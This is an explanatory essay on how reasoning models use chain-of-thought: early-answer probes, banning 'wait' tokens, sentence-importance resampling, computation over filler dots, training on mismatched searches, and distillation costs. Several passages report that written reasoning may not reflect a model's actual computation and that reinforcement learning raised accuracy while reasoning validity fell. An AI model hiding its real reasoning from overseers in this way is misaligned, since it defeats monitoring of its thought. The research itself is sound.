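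A forced answer at the start is close to a direct answer, so the MMLU results show that reasoning models can answer many such questions without written steps. But MMLU mostly tests recall, and a base model may know the same facts, so this isn't yet evidence that reasoning training put the answers into the weights. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe could predict the answer earlier in DeepSeek-R1 than in the smaller models distilled from it, as one would expect if the knowledge came from the larger model's pre-training.

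They also checked whether phrases such as "wait" are only for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. About 2.0% of the steps in those responses were reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Such steps are therefore more common when the answer is uncertain, but it is unclear whether they cause the model to change its answer. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to come after a shift in the probe's prediction, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before one.

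*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether a response would end in a correct answer. Given one response that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked the successful one higher 84% of the time. But the probe predicts success rather than the answer itself, so it may only have detected which questions were easy. On hard problems, it needed more of the reasoning.

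*Why2Speak* (2026) found a case in which the decision came late. It used a probe to predict, at several points in a model's reasoning, whether the model would act or abstain. On the same ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone. It scored 0.976 at the end, but by then the model has usually written down its conclusion, and the probe may only be detecting what was written. Only probes from before or during the reasoning can show whether a model reached its decision earlier.

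### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Software can stop a model's reasoning once the model has settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached a set level of confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, and saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Their abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30% respectively, so the exact figures are uncertain. Either way, much of the reasoning on hard questions was unnecessary, but the model still needed the part before the stopping point.

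Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, shortened the reasoning with NoWait, a method that lowers the probability of certain tokens to almost zero while the model writes. These tokens include "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and also ordinary words such as "but", "however" and "check". The paper compares NoWait with the dummy thinking block that Ma and colleagues had introduced. The table gives accuracy and average token count on AIME 2025.

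| Model | Normal thinking | Words banned | Dummy thinking block |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% (15,240) | 68.0% (10,548) | 40.0% (8,167) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% (16,257) | 62.7% (12,490) | 31.3% (5,549) |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% (14,987) | 64.4% (12,930) | 20.0% (2,165) |

Banning the words shortened the reasoning by 14% to 31% and changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction. With 30 problems and five runs, a two-point difference is three answers out of 150. The dummy block, which removed most of the reasoning, lowered accuracy by 27 to 47 points, although a 10,000-token limit in that condition may have cut off some responses.

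The paper's headline figure is a reduction of "up to 27%–51%" in the length of the reasoning, without a loss of usefulness. The largest reductions came on tasks with images, where accuracy also fell more. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% less, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. With the same method, three Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by distillation lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to distillation, which they think makes a model depend on the structure of the reasoning it copied. The distilled models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, the model they were compared with, so size may be part of the explanation.

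Models still check their work when the words are banned. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B normally derived essentially the same result five times, with remarks about checking again or trying another way. With the words banned, it still identified one solution as invalid and tested the other in both original equations. NoWait therefore shows that these models check more often than they need to, not that checking is useless. Such excess is plausible for models whose training didn't penalise length.

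*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) suggests that short stretches of a chain of thought can give a model useful cues without the model having to reconstruct the whole argument.

### Finding the sentences that matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that determine the answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

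They first repeated the forced-answer test, interrupting the model 100 times at each sentence. Sentences with calculations changed the forced answers most. But this test can miss the importance of a plan, because a model that has just chosen a good plan may not be able to answer until it has carried the plan out.

So they also let the model continue. From each sentence S, they generated 100 complete continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They counted only cases where T had a different meaning, and measured

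$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\big)$$

where A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the final answer with a different one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. The importance is then about 0.58. If the sentence makes no difference, it is 0.

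One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculated an answer of 20. Between sentences 6 and 12, continuations became less and less likely to end correctly. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. It then calculated that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits rather than 20, and eventually traced the discrepancy to the leading 6, which is 110 in binary and not 0110. Forcing an answer straight after sentence 13 doesn't show the benefit of that sentence, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

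Across the 20 responses, the sentences with the most influence on the final answer tended to be plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had less influence by this measure. They may still be necessary, because a model that has a plan will usually do the same calculation even if someone removes the sentence that began it, so the replacement responses contain it too.

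The model also seems to attend to the influential sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads did. The heads tended to attend more to the sentences that the resampling test found influential, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22.

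These results support the earlier suggestion that training could do the search for an approach in advance. If the model had decided in its first sentence to convert the number to decimal, it could have skipped the detour through 20, but it would still have had to do the conversion. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning it already has. But the sample is small, and the model could either solve or fail these problems, so plans may matter less on problems it nearly always solves.

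### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens might help a model even if they have no meaning, because the model does some computation at every token. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with strings of dots. Accuracy didn't rise on any test and fell slightly on some. They also had another model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed almost the same. These results suggest that their chat model relied on the meaning of its reasoning, not the length or exact wording.

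In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. They trained a model with only 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the model has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero when each column is added separately and only the last digit is kept. Here 10, 73 and 27 work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

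A written solution lists the sum of every pair and looks for a third number that cancels it. The pairs don't depend on one another, so the model can compute one sum at each dot, in parallel, and store the results in its activations. The model solved every problem with dots but did much worse without them, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 numbers. On a related puzzle, a model with dots reached 94% accuracy.

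The model needed the right training examples to learn to use dots. Pfau and colleagues trained it on a mix of problems with dots and problems with written solutions that listed the pairs. When the written solutions instead used each result to decide what to compute next, the model did not learn to use dots effectively. Dots also don't remove the limit on serial computation.

In 2024, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that much larger recent models do several steps of reasoning over dots or counting sequences. It recovered intermediate results from the activations at those positions, and found that the positions contribute to the answer and don't merely contain related information. Dots can thus be necessary for an answer even though a person learns nothing from reading them. The robot policies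 that got worse with empty tokens are therefore weak evidence about what a large language model can do with such tokens.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

Written reasoning can also have the wrong meaning, rather than no meaning like the dots. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with its own correct path but with the A* steps from a different maze.

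| Training examples | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, unfamiliar cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search, then solution | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Search from another maze, then solution | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on the wrong searches did slightly better than the one trained on the right ones, though none of the searches it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. In a second set of models, trained on another type of maze, the one trained on wrong searches scored 89.1% and the one trained on right searches scored 56.2%. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the three kinds of example, with largely similar results.

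When they shuffled only some of the searches, however, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of shuffled searches increased. They conclude that the reasoning has to be consistent but doesn't have to be correct. A model may have trouble learning how to use its text if the text is only sometimes relevant.

Further training with GRPO raised accuracy without making the reasoning more valid. In the second set, the model trained on correct searches went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%. But the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single illegal step makes a search invalid by this standard, so many of the invalid searches may still have been partly right. *Jigsaw-R1* similarly reported that answers improved while the written reasoning became less consistent with them.

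Longer reasoning also did not reliably mean a harder problem. On the type of maze a model had trained on, ranking the mazes by the length of its reasoning gave nearly the same order as ranking them by difficulty. On another type, length and difficulty were unrelated. One model solved only five of 100 grids without walls, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

The models trained on searches also wrote a search at test time, while those trained only on solutions wrote none. The comparison therefore doesn't separate what the first group learned in training from what it gained by having more tokens before the answer, so it doesn't prove that reasoning text works only as a training signal. The searches written at test time may have acted like dots, giving the models room for parallel computation. Training on searches may also have taught the models how mazes are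 laid out, since even a search from another maze describes coordinates, walls and distances. Testing the same models without letting them write a search would help to separate these two effects.

The results also shouldn't be generalized to problems that require many dependent steps. Text about a different maze can't carry intermediate results about the present one, so the model presumably solved the maze inside its layers, which limits how many such steps it could take. *Position* (2025), a critique by some of the same researchers, objects to treating such text as a record of thought at all. The maze experiments show that text can be useful without being such a record, but they don't rule out that it sometimes is one.

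### When the text is a record of the computation

A chain of thought is most likely to record the computation when the problem is too hard for the model to answer directly and each step needs the result of the one before, because those results then have to pass through the text. If the text does record the computation, probes and forced answers should fail early in the reasoning, and a change to an intermediate result should carry through to the answer unless the model corrects it. Rewording the text should do no harm, but replacing it with dots or unrelated text should ruin the answer. Passing these tests shows that the answer depends on the meaning of the text, but not that the text reflects what happened inside the model, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out. A written result such as 419,430 can be a reliable record of an intermediate value without revealing how the layers produced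 it or why the model chose that method. On easy questions, the activations may contain the answer before the first word of reasoning, so it is safer to treat the text as an explanation that the model might have written for an answer it already had.

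## Using solved problems as training data, and what it saves

After a model has answered, its developer can train another model on its chain of thought. In January 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that this was much of the point of a model like o1. On this view, o1 tries many approaches, using a lot of compute, until one reaches the right answer. The developer removes the failed attempts and trains the next model on the solution that remains. That model reaches such solutions more directly, so it can use its own thinking on harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

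Training a model on problems solved through long thinking is expert iteration, with long thinking as the expert. If it works as well as it did in board games, most of the thinking will happen in the developer's data centres before release, and thinking will matter mainly through training. Users will get a model that thinks little, or a small, cheap copy of one, and may never see the expensive models that produced its training data.

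Gwern was guessing at OpenAI's methods without inside knowledge, and doubted they would work equally well in every subject. A program can check a number or run code, but there is no comparable test of whether a new theorem is worth having. Other developers have published enough about their own models for readers to check most steps of the argument.

### Training on successful attempts

Training a model on its own successful reasoning is older than reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and about ten worked examples. GPT-J wrote out reasoning for each training question, and software kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer. They trained the model on that reasoning, had the improved model try all the questions again, and repeated this until scores stopped rising. Each round of training started again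 from the original GPT-J, so only the reasoning text carried over from one round to the next.

The loop stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining questions. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the answer as a hint. One of their example questions is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model only has to explain why it is correct, and the explanation then goes into the training data without the hint.

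On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the final STaR model scored 72.5%. GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained only on answers, and a model thirty times its size scored 73.0%. The STaR model wrote out its reasoning before every test answer and the GPT-J model trained only on answers did not, so the 12.5-point gap between them combines the effects of reasoning during training and at test time.

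DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale. R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues had trained purely with reinforcement learning, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek filtered these outputs heavily and used them to start training a second model. After reinforcement learning on that model, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 of its best reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek then went back to the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on the whole collection. The released R1 therefore got its reasoning from text that earlier models had written, rather than by inheriting their weights. DeepSeek then trained it with a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning.

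DeepSeek also trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that they did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model took 17,920 hours of GPU time. Distilling larger models into the same starting model gave significantly better results with about a tenth of that time. Reinforcement learning also failed to raise pass@64, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add solutions that a model would otherwise not sample.

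So one model's thinking can clearly improve another model. But these students learned to think at length, as their teachers did, and one of them is the model that spent 6,099 tokens finding that xy is 25.

### Shortening the solutions

DeepSeek had already published a version of Gwern's next step, in which the successor learns from cleaned-up solutions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the chat version of DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking block, learned from the outputs of an internal R1 model. Those outputs were accurate but too long, poorly formatted and full of overthinking.

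To avoid the dead ends in R1's responses, DeepSeek first trained an intermediate expert model for each subject on two kinds of example. One kind paired a problem with an ordinary response, and the other paired the same problem with R1's response and an instruction to reflect and verify. During reinforcement learning, the expert learned to combine the two styles even without the instruction. DeepSeek then had the experts write solutions, selected the good ones and trained V3 on them.

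To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained one copy of its older V2.5 model on short solutions and another on data from the experts. On LiveCodeBench, the experts' data raised the score from 31.1% to 37.4%, while the average response grew only from 718 tokens to 783. This is good evidence for the learned behaviour account, because 9% more text is unlikely to explain a 6-point gain. On MATH-500, the score rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but responses nearly doubled in length, from 769 tokens to 1,510, so the model may have improved partly because it had learned to write more.

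V3 also gives a rough idea of how much a model can gain without long thinking. It solved 39.2% of AIME 2024 problems with responses of at most 8,192 tokens. R1-Zero, which started from the same base model, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Measured from the same 15.6%, V3's post-training gained 23.6 points, about 38% of R1-Zero's 62.3. This gain can't all be attributed to R1's outputs, because V3 also trained on many other examples and went through its own reinforcement learning.

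Removing dead ends may also do harm, which could be why one of He and colleagues' self-distillation methods made a thinking model worse. Gwern suggested first rewarding any route to the right answer, however wasteful, and asking for shorter solutions only once the model is succeeding.

### A student with many teachers

By 2026, DeepSeek had changed how it passes skills between models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each trained with GRPO for a subject such as mathematics or programming. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of thinking by varying the length penalty. A single student model then learned from all of them. The student wrote its own response to each problem, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards those of the relevant specialist.

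The teachers therefore correct whatever the student writes, including its mistakes, whereas the next model in Gwern's description copies finished solutions. DeepSeek also extended the method to tasks that no program can check, by having a model grade responses against written criteria and training that model to grade better. This partly addresses Gwern's doubt about other subjects, although a model's grade is less reliable than the result of a game of Go.

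The finished model has a no-thinking mode and two levels of thinking. These are scores for the larger version, V4-Pro.

| Test | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
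| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

In competition mathematics, the student could use most of what it had learned only when it was thinking. It scored 31.7% with thinking off, but the prompt still asked it to reason step by step, so that score doesn't measure direct answers. DeepSeek also limited the context to 8,000 tokens with thinking off, compared with 128,000 or more with it on, so some responses may have reached the limit before finishing.

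Turning thinking off lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 7 points, compared with 63.5 on HMMT. The earlier evidence on agents only suggested this difference between coding agents and mathematics. Both the in-context account and the learned behaviour account predict it, so it doesn't favour either one.

The smaller V4-Flash beat V4-Pro on HMMT with thinking off (40.8% to 31.7%) but did slightly worse with thinking on. V4-Pro did better on most tests, so a no-thinking math score probably depends a good deal on how the developer trained that mode, and is an unreliable measure of what the weights contain.

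Alibaba also trains its small Qwen3 models to answer both with and without thinking. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), they are distilled from the largest Qwen3 models, and part of that training teaches them to respond straight after an empty thinking block. But Qwen3-8B still loses most of its score on AIME 2024 when thinking is off.

Some of these successors learned to reason as their teacher models did, and V3 learned to reason in fewer tokens than R1, but none learned to solve hard mathematics without writing out their reasoning. Models are getting better at answering in a single pass, but reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Growth in model size may partly explain the improvement.

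### When the training pays for itself

A successor that reasons in fewer tokens can still save a lot of money. Suppose that the extra training costs D and reduces the cost of each query by s, with no loss of quality. After N queries, the developer has saved sN, so the training has paid for itself when

$$N=\frac{D}{s}$$

Training that costs 2 million dollars and saves 2 cents per query pays for itself after 100 million queries. If the trained model is replaced by a better one after six months, it has to answer about 550,000 queries a day to break even. A cheaper model that makes more mistakes saves less than the difference in price, because someone has to deal with the mistakes.

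D has to include the cost of failed attempts. If a model solves a problem once in four tries, each solution in the training data costs as much as four attempts. But one set of solutions can train several students, and training the student may cost very little. Alibaba's distillation run took around 1,800 GPU-hours, or 3,600 dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour. A saving of 2 cents per query would cover that after 180,000 queries. This excludes the cost of training the teachers.

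The rule explains why the same training can be worthwhile for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users but not for a company with one difficult question, which would spend less by letting an existing model think for a long time.

### Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning buys

A developer could also shorten the thinking by doing more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that this is inefficient, because the developer would need about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers.

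He took these figures from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's AIME score rising, one with the amount of reinforcement learning and the other with the amount of compute the model uses to answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the tick marks show that both scales are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold increase.

With 100 times as much compute for answering, o1 went from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it went from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second line as half as steep as the first. On a logarithmic scale, a line half as steep needs twice as many tenfold increases to rise by the same amount, so

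$$\text{increase in reinforcement learning}=(\text{increase in answering compute})^2$$

Squaring 100 gives 10,000, but the rounded percentages give a smaller figure if taken literally. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times as much.

Ord checked the estimate against OpenAI's later charts. In one, scores on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes about 7,400 times as much reinforcement learning. In another, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, after about ten times as much reinforcement learning. This fits the square rule, which predicts a reduction by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10.

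GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests. This is weaker support, because Ord doesn't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had. He notes only that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would produce a saving of this size.

Ord doesn't conclude that the reinforcement learning was a waste. At first it was tiny compared with pre-training, so increasing it cost little. If pre-training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9 units. By Ord's estimate, it also removes two-thirds of the tokens used to answer queries, so it pays for itself once the developer would otherwise have spent 13.5 units on answering them. If reinforcement learning already costs 100 units, the same tenfold increase adds 900, and the break-even point rises to 1,350 units.

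A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that second situation by July 2025. Ord expected the other leading developers to follow soon, and inferred that further progress would depend mostly on longer outputs, which cost money each time the model is used.

He also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This assumes that 100 times as much training is worth 1,000 times as much compute for answering, a figure he then squares. In Hex, Jones found that 10 times as much training was worth 15 times as much compute for answering. At that rate, 100 times as much training is worth 225 times as much compute for answering, and the gain would take only about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate of a million is therefore much less certain than the comparison of the two graphs.

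Ord's figures describe reinforcement learning, not distillation. If OpenAI trained o3 on problems that o1 had solved, as Gwern supposed, then o3's threefold saving already includes the benefit of that training, and reinforcement learning alone saved less than threefold. If OpenAI didn't, his charts don't show how well Gwern's cycle works.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, giving it more compute for answering is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. It objects to the 10,000-fold figure and to the idea that the cost of long outputs will last.

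The figure depends on slopes that Ord read from a few points on graphs without numbers. The slopes also depend on the training method, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI cites a study in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. Doubling the slope would close Ord's gap, because 100 times as much reinforcement learning would then match 100 times as much compute for answering. But that study used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so the advantage might not hold for larger training runs.

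Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens on a low reasoning setting. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year.

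This is the best evidence here that newer models can reach the same score with less reasoning, but it doesn't show why. GPT-5.2 may have learned from earlier models' solutions, though it may also have had better pre-training or a larger network. It still reasoned, writing 5 million tokens. Epoch AI says cheaper hardware and more efficient software also help lower costs, and neither changes what a model has learned. Epoch AI also warns that the trend may look faster than it is, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

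Falling costs also complicate the break-even rule. Suppose that the model in the earlier example answers 100 million queries a year, but the 2 cents saved on each one shrinks steadily by a factor of 10 per year. All the savings it will ever make then add up to

$$\frac{2\ \text{million dollars}}{\ln 10}\approx 870{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

and the training never pays for itself. With a fivefold decline, the total is about 1.24 million dollars, which still isn't enough. The real decline in savings may be slower, because distillation is itself one of the reasons that costs fall. But a developer who wants to recover the cost of training has to do so quickly.

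### Cheaper old tasks and expensive new ones

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because they follow different tasks. Epoch AI considers how the cost of one task changes over time. In its example, the first AI able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold per year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

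Meanwhile, newer models can do harder jobs. If the hardest job available each year costs 50,000 dollars when a model first manages it, a customer who always wants the hardest job pays that price every year, which is Ord's concern. Epoch AI's figures describe a customer who wants the same interface every year and pays 1% of the original price by the third year.

New tasks tend to need long outputs because they have more steps, and Epoch AI sees little sign that reinforcement learning fits more of those steps into a single pass through the network. Models also have no clean solution to learn from until one of them has found it. Gwern's cycle therefore needs long, compute-heavy thinking on unsolved problems, even if it lets models handle solved ones with little compute.
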